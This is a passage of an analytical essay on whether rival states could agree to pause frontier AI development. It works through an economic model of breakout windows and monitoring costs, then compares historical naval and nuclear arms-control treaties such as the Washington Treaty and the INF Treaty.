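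During the delay, the US arsenal grew from about ten atomic bombs in 1946 to roughly 26,000 nuclear warheads in 1972. By then the American and Soviet governments were no longer discussing how to prevent an arms race. Satellites had made an agreement possible, but they couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons therefore limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and both countries went on putting more warheads on each missile.

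The superpowers built these satellites to spy on each other, and the satellites later helped arms control. The AI race is also producing useful by-products. Nvidia has added features to its chips that keep customers' data private during processing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that two governments could use these features to test a model without either seeing the other's secrets, although current chips may not be secure enough to resist a powerful state.

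Other researchers are designing tools specifically for treaties. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that governments could quickly add to existing data centres. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) similarly estimates that it would take less than two years to design and test a tamper-proof processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check its work. Harack expects such research to make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk for the countries that open their data centres.

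If governments paid for this work now, they could plausibly have much better tools by 2029. But a monitoring device is useless until a data centre's owner lets someone install it, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile silo without the owner's consent. The device also can't detect chips in a building that inspectors have never found.

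## Can an agreement hold once the rivals have built up enough to break out quickly?

A government that catches its rival cheating still needs time to respond before it loses its position. The more chips the rival has, the less time the government has to respond. Gan's economic model, the source of the payoff table near the start, estimates how long a pause between two countries could last before that time became too short. In the main example, the pause holds for 18.9 months.

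### How long a follower needs to catch up

The example has a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, by copying what the leader has already worked out. Gan shows that if its own research runs at a steady speed, it draws level after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a.

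G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader stops. Each month, the follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap. So u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap each month and at first brings 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research. Then T* is ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months. A follower that starts six months behind needs twice its initial lag to catch up because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion brings half as much progress, and closing the last of it depends on the follower's own slow research.

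The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan also runs a fuller simulation that matches these figures, in which the follower's research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve.

### What each side will pay for monitoring

Gan's payoffs are 2.5 each for a mutual pause, 1.0 each for a race, 3.2 for advancing alone and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the honest country restarts, because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. The cheating country then also gets 1.0.

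Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout, and w the response window in months. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−mw), so a country that cheats can expect

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

Cheating stops being attractive when its value is no more than 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement. That requires mw to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from a pause compared with a race. The agreement can therefore hold only if

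27 × 0.383 / w ≤ 1.5, which means w ≥ 6.89 months.

With a shorter breakout window, inspectors would have to work so fast that they would cost more than the agreement is worth. A longer window makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a country that expects its rival to race will still race.

Deterrence alone is a low standard of safety. With a 12-month window, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout costs each country 0.86 and has only a 32% chance of catching one in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By the same formula, cutting that success rate to 10% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the deal.

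### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, the pause stops both countries from improving their AI systems, but they keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. After two years each has 16 times as much. The visible gap between their systems hasn't changed, but a secret programme launched then would close it much faster than one launched at the start of the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Does the pause hold? |
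|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would gain enough from the pause to justify paying them.

A treaty that fixed its inspection standard at the start would become inadequate sooner. Detecting any breakout within ten months, for example, would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, when a follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or an earlier date for ending the pause.

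### What would make a pause last longer?

Small changes to the assumptions move the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The honest country needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
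| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold until it was nearly over. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need better terms.

Matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries are then willing to pay more for monitoring and have less reason to cheat, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to check that the follower was doing the research, but the research still helps unless this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

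Anthropic's spending on compute is doubling about every six months. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the world's stock of chips will double only about every 11 months, which would give a pause more time. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding compute, the window in Gan's model wouldn't shrink at all. A cap on chip production could therefore do more to preserve a pause than a somewhat better inspection system.

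### Can a pause start too early?

Gan's payoffs assume that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but in the scenario behind the model the risk is 80%. At that risk, the honest country would no longer be willing to respond to a breakout. Restarting would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting would be worth at least 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0, because it saves most of the development cost. If the rival knows that the honest country would rather let it win than restart, no amount of monitoring will deter the rival.

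Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so after 6.1 months the threat to restart the race becomes credible. The shrinking window then ends cooperation at month 10.4. Fear of a renewed race can therefore hold the agreement together only between those two points, and something else would have to do so for the first six months.

A much lower risk doesn't help either. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from a pause that it lasts just 0.1 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 5.3 months.

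Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a different reason why restraint can come too early. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### What if the rivals are nearly equal?

When two countries pause at the same level, the one that cheats is ahead immediately. If any lead at all were decisive, no monitoring could deter a breakout. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive, and measures it by the progress a country would make at full speed in a given number of months from the start of the pause.

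Suppose a 12-month lead is decisive. In the model, research capacity doubles every year, since returns diminish as compute grows, so it rises from 1 to 2 over those 12 months. After a 24-month pause, it is 4. The work done over any period is proportional to the increase in capacity, so the same progress now requires capacity to rise only from 4 to 5. At one doubling every 12 months, that takes 12 × log₂(5/4) = 3.86 months.

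At the same point in the main example, the window is 5.74 months. A pause between equal rivals holds only until month 12.4. The pause never holds if a six-month lead is decisive, and it holds until month 22.8 if a cheating rival needs an 18-month lead.

The follower in the main example is also weaker than China probably is. Its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about 14% as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Gan also tests followers whose research is equivalent to about 7% and 18% of the leader's compute. They are still six months behind but depend less on copying. The pause holds until month 8.0 with the first and month 2.5 with the second. If Chinese labs use their compute as productively as American ones, the pause would realistically hold until sometime between those two dates.

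### What this means for a late start

These dates count from the day a pause begins. An existing agreement would fail at month 18.9, but that is not a deadline for signing one. The inputs are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. How the window shrinks is therefore a more useful result than the exact date.

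The model gives some support to the view that countries can race first and agree later. In a full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9, which is above the 6.89 months an agreement needs. The follower's compute grows during the race, but the leader keeps advancing too. During a pause, the leader stops advancing while the follower's capacity to break out keeps growing. In the main example, the catch-up time takes just under a year to fall from 9.9 months to 6.89, so a late pause might last about that long.

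But the leader can cheat as well, and pausing late makes this riskier. The simulation begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but progress accelerates so sharply that a leader that secretly resumed after a pause at the halfway point of that progress could finish in about three. The follower's monitoring is worthwhile only if the leader would need at least 6.89 months to finish. On these numbers, the countries would have to pause within about 11 months of the start.

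That is a rough extension of Gan's example, which assumes a 12-month window for catching the leader. It suggests that if AI still can't automate its own development, a few more years of racing might do little harm, but once it can, a few months could make an agreement fail.

Gan's main example may also exaggerate the danger from the follower. In the simulation, a follower that cheats for the whole 36 months does overtake the paused leader, but then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, the leader's cheating is the bigger worry.

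A late start could also change the cost of monitoring, which Gan holds fixed. Scattered chips would raise that cost, and better tools would lower it. With a 12-month window, an agreement becomes impossible from the outset if monitoring costs 74% more than in the example. With a 9.9-month window, a 44% increase is enough.

### When inspection reveals too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think monitoring usually costs very little compared with an arms race. They think agreements are rare because of what inspectors might learn.

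In their model, inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would do better to attack or rearm than to keep the agreement. Suppose inspectors must visit 60 of a country's 100 military sites to be confident it is complying, but visiting more than 40 would show them how to defeat its defences. No number of visits satisfies both governments, so they can't make a deal even if both want one.

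If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however quickly one side could arm, because inspectors could watch everything. Gan's model gives a similar result when monitoring is almost free, because even a very short window is then enough. The two models differ on what makes monitoring difficult. For AI, exposing secrets is probably a bigger obstacle than the money, which looks manageable. Plan A's first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, while four American companies will spend over $700 billion on capital projects this year.

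Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and he had suspended the programmes by 1996. But inspectors needed to see his palaces and question staff in the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the visits to protect himself, American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

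Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never agreed on limits for aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such a limit. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how few weapons it had.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that both sides will accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors looking for medium-range missiles be allowed to go anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept this on its own territory. In later talks it offered access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987.

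Coe and Vaynman picked these cases to test their theory in different settings, so we can't infer from them what share of all failures it explains. The cases do show that governments have turned down inspections for this reason even when they didn't intend to cheat.

AI chips are more like aircraft than battleships because they also have civilian uses. The same chip can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states may want to curb a military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the technology. A total ban on large data centres would be easier to check from outside than a ban on certain kinds of training, but it would sacrifice most of the industry.

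The risk that inspections will reveal secrets depends on what else is in the building. A commercial data centre holds few military secrets, though it holds the company's models and methods. If armed forces move AI work into the same buildings, or governments take over the leading labs, inspectors will see far more that a rival could exploit. A longer race makes both more likely, and cheaper monitoring wouldn't reduce this risk.

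This problem gets worse during a pause because the window shrinks. By month 24 in Gan's example, inspectors need to be about twice as likely to find a breakout in any given month as they were at the start. If they do this by seeing more, an agreement that was safe when the countries signed it could become too revealing to continue.

### Would it help to build a lead first?

Some people want the United States to get further ahead before it bargains. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) urges Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping chip smuggling, closing off overseas data centres and preventing Chinese labs from distilling American models. The company supports talks with China on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

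Gan's model supports part of this argument. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by stopping distillation, lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. A bigger lead can also offset a rival's compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and nothing to copy, it would have to be at least 11.6 months behind for a pause to work at all, so the 12-month lead that Anthropic wants would be barely enough.

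A lead is useful even without an agreement, because the leader can use it to pause alone. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a 12-month mutual pause cuts it to 27%. Both figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes. If the follower instead continues to the end with its weaker safety research, the risk is 94% even with the leader's pause. A mutual pause can also last longer, and extending it to 24 months cuts the risk to 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes.

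Building a lead reduces what the rival can expect from a deal. So far, each country has expected half the control if they race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower expects 45%, and a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 1.8) − 0.2 = 2.32 to the follower instead of 2.5. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The follower therefore has less to lose by cheating and will pay less for monitoring, so the agreement needs a longer window.

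| Leader's share of control in a race | Window the agreement needs (months) | Last month at which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.4 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| 65% | 13.5 | Never holds |

Gan gives the first four rows, and the last follows from the same formula. All five rows assume that the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, but a real lead would lengthen that time too. Gan doesn't link the two effects, but they can be compared using these figures. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the window, which strengthens the agreement at the start only if the leader's expected share rises from 50% to no more than about 57%.

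A very large lead also weakens the leader's interest in a deal. Suppose the leader expects 68% of the control in a race. The follower would give up, because it would get 0.60 by doing so and 0.57 by racing. The leader would then get 3.2 by advancing alone, more than the 3.15 it would get from a mutual pause. Even with an 80% share, it would gain only 0.38 from a deal, before accounting for monitoring, compared with 1.5 if the rivals were equal. These cases fall outside the range that Gan studies, but they suggest a weakness in the plan to negotiate later, because a country that succeeds in building the lead may no longer want to negotiate.

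Anthropic might reply that the United States wouldn't need a treaty by then. In its favourable scenario for 2028, new American models have abilities that China won't match until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules. But in Gan's payoffs, a lone leader still runs a 20% risk of catastrophe, twice the risk under a mutual pause. Anthropic also expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028. If it is right, talks delayed until the United States has this lead could start after AI has begun to automate its own development, when it is hardest to keep the leader from breaking out of a pause.

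Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual one. This proposal fits the table better than a plan to stay ahead indefinitely, because the follower gains more from an agreement that improves its prospects.

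Amodei's September plan falls between the two. He wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the third of three steps, after placing outside evaluators in the labs and coordination among democracies. But he says the steps needn't happen strictly in that order, so Washington could tighten its controls and negotiate at the same time. It would then have to offer China a reason to accept second place, such as a share in the benefits of AI or a limit on how far ahead American labs may get.

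## When did rivals recover a chance they had missed?

Rivals have sometimes accepted arms agreements on unequal terms. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, ten years after Britain and Germany had failed to agree on a naval limit. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, five years after both governments had turned down a much milder deal. Of these two cases, only the American and Soviet one involved the same rivals recovering a chance they had missed.

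### Britain and Germany fail to agree

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a great battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted two big ships for every three British ones. He thought this would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal world power (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Britain responded by building faster, launching 29 battleships and battlecruisers between 1908 and 1912, while Germany launched 17 (Maurer, 2014).

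In February 1912 Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin for talks. Röhl (2014), in *Doomed to failure*, traces the visit to two businessmen, the German shipping director Albert Ballin and the financier Sir Ernest Cassel. Germany wanted a political promise in return for naval concessions. Its first draft required each country to observe "at least a benevolent neutrality" if the other went to war, as quoted in a 1915 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. That could have obliged Britain to stand aside while Germany defeated France. The German chancellor then softened the demand so that it depended on who had started the war, but Britain still refused, according to *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*. Tirpitz could also block any naval deal he disliked. Bönker thinks the talks had no chance of succeeding, because neither side would accept an agreement that put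 it at a disadvantage.

A month later Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, publicly proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany skipped the three big ships it planned for 1913, Britain would skip five. He repeated the offer twice in 1913, with Britain skipping four ships and Germany two. Maurer reports that the last version would have saved Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. Foreign observers could probably have checked that both sides kept to the deal, although in 1909 many people in Britain had suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its shipbuilding.

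The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In February 1914 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that Germany would refuse even a formal offer. He worried that a pause would encourage his opponents in parliament, and a pause might also have put shipyard workers out of a job. Churchill had opponents at home too, among them the Conservatives and senior diplomats. Maurer believes Churchill meant the offer seriously, while Bönker dismisses as propaganda all talk of naval holidays after the failure of 1912. Either way, Germany's leaders didn't want the deal, so the two countries probably didn't miss a chance.

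Britain and Germany might have had a later chance to agree on naval limits. According to Seligmann (2024) in *Britannia Victorious*, the British naval attaché in Berlin thought that Britain's resolve after 1912 had discredited the Germans who wanted a still larger fleet. By the spring of 1914 even Tirpitz had concluded that building more ships would be counterproductive, though the Kaiser still wanted them. When war broke out, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany was clearly losing the race, but nobody can know whether a few more years would have brought it to an agreement. In 1919, after Germany's defeat, German crews sank most of the fleet's modern battleships at Scapa Flow to keep the Allies from taking them.

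### The Washington Treaty of 1922

By then the winners of the war were in a naval arms race with each other. The United States had approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, Japan planned eight of each, and Britain ordered new ships in reply. All three wanted to save money.

Japan could not win this race. When negotiations began, it had 55% as many battleships and battlecruisers as the United States but only 18% of its economic output, according to *Washington Naval Treaty*. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that if Japan accepted a limit, the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. Other Japanese officers argued instead that Japan had to prepare for an inevitable war against the much richer United States.

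Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by listing the ships that each country should scrap. He offered to give up 15 that the United States was still building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Five countries signed a treaty less than three months later. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these limits for capital ships, which meant battleships and battlecruisers, and for aircraft carriers:

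| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Ratio for capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan could each keep the ships on an agreed list, and had to dispose of nearly all the others, "built or building". They had six months to make those ships unfit for war and another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the total at more than 1.6 million tons.

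Governments therefore gave up ships on which they had already spent a great deal. Of the 15 unfinished ships that Hughes had offered to scrap, the United States completed two, converted two into aircraft carriers and gave up the other eleven. One of these, the *Washington*, was about three-quarters complete when the navy sank it in target practice in 1924. But money already spent still influenced the bargaining. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that schoolchildren had helped to pay for. To restore the balance, the negotiators let the United States finish its two ships and Britain build two new ones.

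The treaty also set a ten-year naval holiday, during which no country could start a new capital ship apart from those exceptions and a few ships for France and Italy. Churchill had asked Germany for a one-year holiday. In 1930 the five countries agreed to extend the holiday to the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

In return for Japan accepting a smaller fleet, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones across much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan made the same promise for several of its own islands. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American and British fleets would have struggled to fight in Japanese waters, so Japan was safer than you would expect from the ratio of fleet sizes.

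No inspectors enforced any of this. Each government had to tell the others when it approved, began and finished a replacement ship, and give the ship's weight and main dimensions. Spies could count the ships but not weigh them, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers turned out to be heavier than the rules allowed.

The competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have. Navies soon began building cruisers as large as the rules permitted. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927, and the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their totals only in 1930.

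Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. In December 1934, with the military gaining power in Tokyo, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker successor without Japan (NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Five years after the Washington Treaty ended, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. The treaty had prevented a race in the most expensive weapons of the time for almost 15 years, but it hadn't settled who would dominate the Pacific.

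The conference also didn't recover the chance that Britain and Germany had missed. Germany wasn't there, because it had already lost the war and its fleet. The two countries did sign a naval agreement in 1935, but it allowed Germany to rearm, letting it build up to 35% of Britain's tonnage, far more than the peace treaty of 1919 had allowed. Hitler renounced the agreement less than four years later. The war of 1914 had permanently ended the original rivals' chance, though other countries later used Churchill's idea.

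### The walk in the woods

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach almost any target in Western Europe. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) describes how NATO replied on 12 December 1979 by linking new American missiles to an offer of talks. NATO planned to deploy 572 missiles, with 108 fast Pershing IIs and 464 slower cruise missiles in five European countries (Congressional Research Service, 1983). The first were due in 1983, which gave the negotiators about four years.

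President Ronald Reagan opened with the "zero option" in November 1981, offering to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own. Few people thought this was possible. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had told colleagues that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze. Time magazine called the offer nonnegotiable, partly because the Kremlin had spent billions of rubles on the SS-20. Moscow rejected it and wanted a limit that also counted British and French weapons.

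In July 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the woods near Geneva and sketched a compromise. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet launchers would carry SS-20s and the American ones cruise missiles, and the United States would give up the Pershing II, which Moscow feared most. The Soviet Union could keep another 90 SS-20s in Asia. British and French weapons wouldn't count.

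Nitze had gone well beyond his instructions. Thomas Graham, a member of his delegation, recalls in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of diplomats' memories, that Reagan and the military chiefs at first looked favorably on the plan. Then Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who had been out of town, heard about it and persuaded Weinberger to oppose it. Peter Swiers, then at the State Department, thought the plan was flawed because compliance would be hard to check. Mobile missiles are easy to hide, and an observer who saw one could not tell whether it was among the permitted 75, whereas under a complete ban a single missile would prove a violation. Swiers also thought that the United States could not abandon the zero option after urging its allies to support it.

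The Kremlin rejected the compromise too. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* suggests that Moscow hoped to end up with no American missiles in Europe at all. This was reasonable, since huge protests against the missiles were under way in several of the countries due to receive them. Edward Rowny, another American negotiator, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow refused before Washington did.

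This comes closer to a missed chance than the naval talks, because two experienced negotiators wrote down terms that each thought his government might accept. But both governments refused, and if Swiers was right, they couldn't have verified compliance very well. In March 1983 Reagan offered a similar compromise, which would have left each side with an equal number of warheads rather than none, without success.

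On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the Pershing II, and the next day the Soviet negotiators walked out. The number of SS-20s had grown from 140 to 360 since NATO's decision.

### The treaty of 1987

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The following January he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, with the missiles in Europe among the first to be eliminated. When he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he accepted most of the old zero option, but only as part of a package that also restricted Reagan's planned missile shield. The United States refused the package.

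Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package on 28 February 1987. Savranskaya and Blanton found in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had convinced him to do it. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev needed a smaller treaty first if he wanted a larger one on long-range weapons while Reagan was still president. By July the Soviet Union had also agreed in principle to exchange data and admit inspectors, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

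The hardest concession for the Soviet armed forces was the SS-23, a new missile that they had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the ban's 500-kilometre threshold. Gorbachev gave it up in April without consulting his top general, who had been kept out of that part of the meeting. The defence minister called this a "state crime". A few weeks later a young West German landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister. Internal Soviet papers weaken the generals' complaint that the missile fell outside the ban, because they show that it could fly up to 600 kilometres.

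Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or ordinary warheads. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The deal went much further than the one they had missed:

| | Formula of 1982 | Treaty of 1987 |
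|---|---|---|
| SS-20s in Europe | 75 | 0 |
| SS-20s in Asia | 90 | 0 |
| American cruise missile launchers in Europe | 75 | 0 |
| Pershing II missiles | 0 | 0 |
| Missiles with a range of 500–1,000 km | Not banned | 0 |
| Inspectors on the other side's territory | None agreed | Yes, for 13 years |

The treaty still left many weapons unrestricted. Both countries kept the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed, and they could go on building similar missiles for ships and aircraft.

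Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how the inspections worked. Each country first declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were. In July and August 1988 inspectors visited about 160 sites to check these declarations and generally found them accurate. They then watched crews burn, crush, blow up or cut apart the missiles.

Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared bases and support sites, including ones that had closed. The limit was 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for another five, or 185 in all. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing but didn't name the site until they had been in the country for at least four hours. The hosts then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Up to 30 inspectors also lived beside one missile factory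 in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

These inspections ended on schedule in 2001, ten years after the last missile was destroyed. After that, neither country had a right under the treaty to inspect the other's sites. Washington later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019 (Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*), 31 years after it came into force.

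### Did the missiles or Gorbachev bring it about?

Many Western officials credit the deployment for the treaty. Rowny believes that if Nitze had bargained away the Pershing II in 1982, there would never have been a satisfactory treaty. A diplomat writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes the early talks as time-fillers while everyone waited to see whether NATO would stay united enough to install the missiles. Soviet evidence supports this view too, since Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple" and the treaty removed the missile.

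Savranskaya and Blanton give more weight to a change in Soviet thinking. By the mid-1970s, they write, Soviet military planners had realised that a nuclear war in Europe would leave their own armies unable to advance. Communist doctrine kept them from saying so openly, and a series of sick and ageing leaders did nothing about it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's belligerence had only made Moscow more stubborn. Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race that he considered dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy, and he came to trust Reagan after meeting him.

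The order of events suggests that the deployment doesn't fully explain the treaty. The deployment immediately led to the walkout, and the two Soviet leaders before Gorbachev faced the same missiles without offering anything like the deal of 1987. Fear of the Pershing II also doesn't explain why Gorbachev gave up the SS-23, or why he offered more intrusive inspections than the United States was willing to accept on its own soil. But without the deployment, the United States would have had much less to give him in return. The missiles probably explain why he wanted this particular treaty, and his change of policy explains why he was willing to concede so much to get it.

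If so, the failure of 1982 led to a better agreement, but the officials who rejected Nitze's compromise could not have known that a leader like Gorbachev would take over within three years. Several of them had supported the zero option because they expected Moscow to refuse it. In the meantime, both sides kept nuclear missiles in Europe that could reach their targets within minutes, and a false alarm could have started a war.

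## When did a missed chance come back only in part?

The 1987 treaty went further than the deal that failed in 1982. Three other chances to limit nuclear weapons came back only in part. The United States and the Soviet Union could have stopped missiles with several warheads before either had finished testing them, but later settled for a high limit on their number. They discussed ending all nuclear tests, then left underground tests legal. A plan to put atomic energy under international control failed, and a later treaty let five countries keep their bombs.

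### Missiles with several warheads

Most early long-range missiles carried a single warhead. In the 1960s American engineers developed missiles that could send several warheads to different targets, a technology called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The Pentagon wanted it partly because the Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow, and several warheads are harder to shoot down than one.

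MIRVs also increase the temptation to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to fire all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 silos. With three, it could destroy all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and have 333 left. In a crisis, each government would have reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

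The first American test flight took place on 16 August 1968. President Lyndon Johnson hoped to open arms talks that autumn, and the diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that Johnson would have been prepared to propose a ban (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Four days after the test, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks fell through.

By June 1969, five months into Richard Nixon's presidency, the United States had made seven test flights of MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target, and planned 21 more over the next year. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to "stop where we are", with no more missile silos, no missile defences and no MIRVs. Nixon forbade Smith to propose this to the Soviets, so nobody knows whether they would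 have agreed.

### Why the ban had to come before the tests were finished

A new missile has to fly many times before a government will rely on it, and other countries can watch the flights with radar and satellites. They could therefore check a ban on MIRV flight tests from outside. A committee of presidential advisers told Nixon this and, according to a document in the National Security Archive, suggested that he ask for a flight-test ban in addition to what the Soviet Union was offering.

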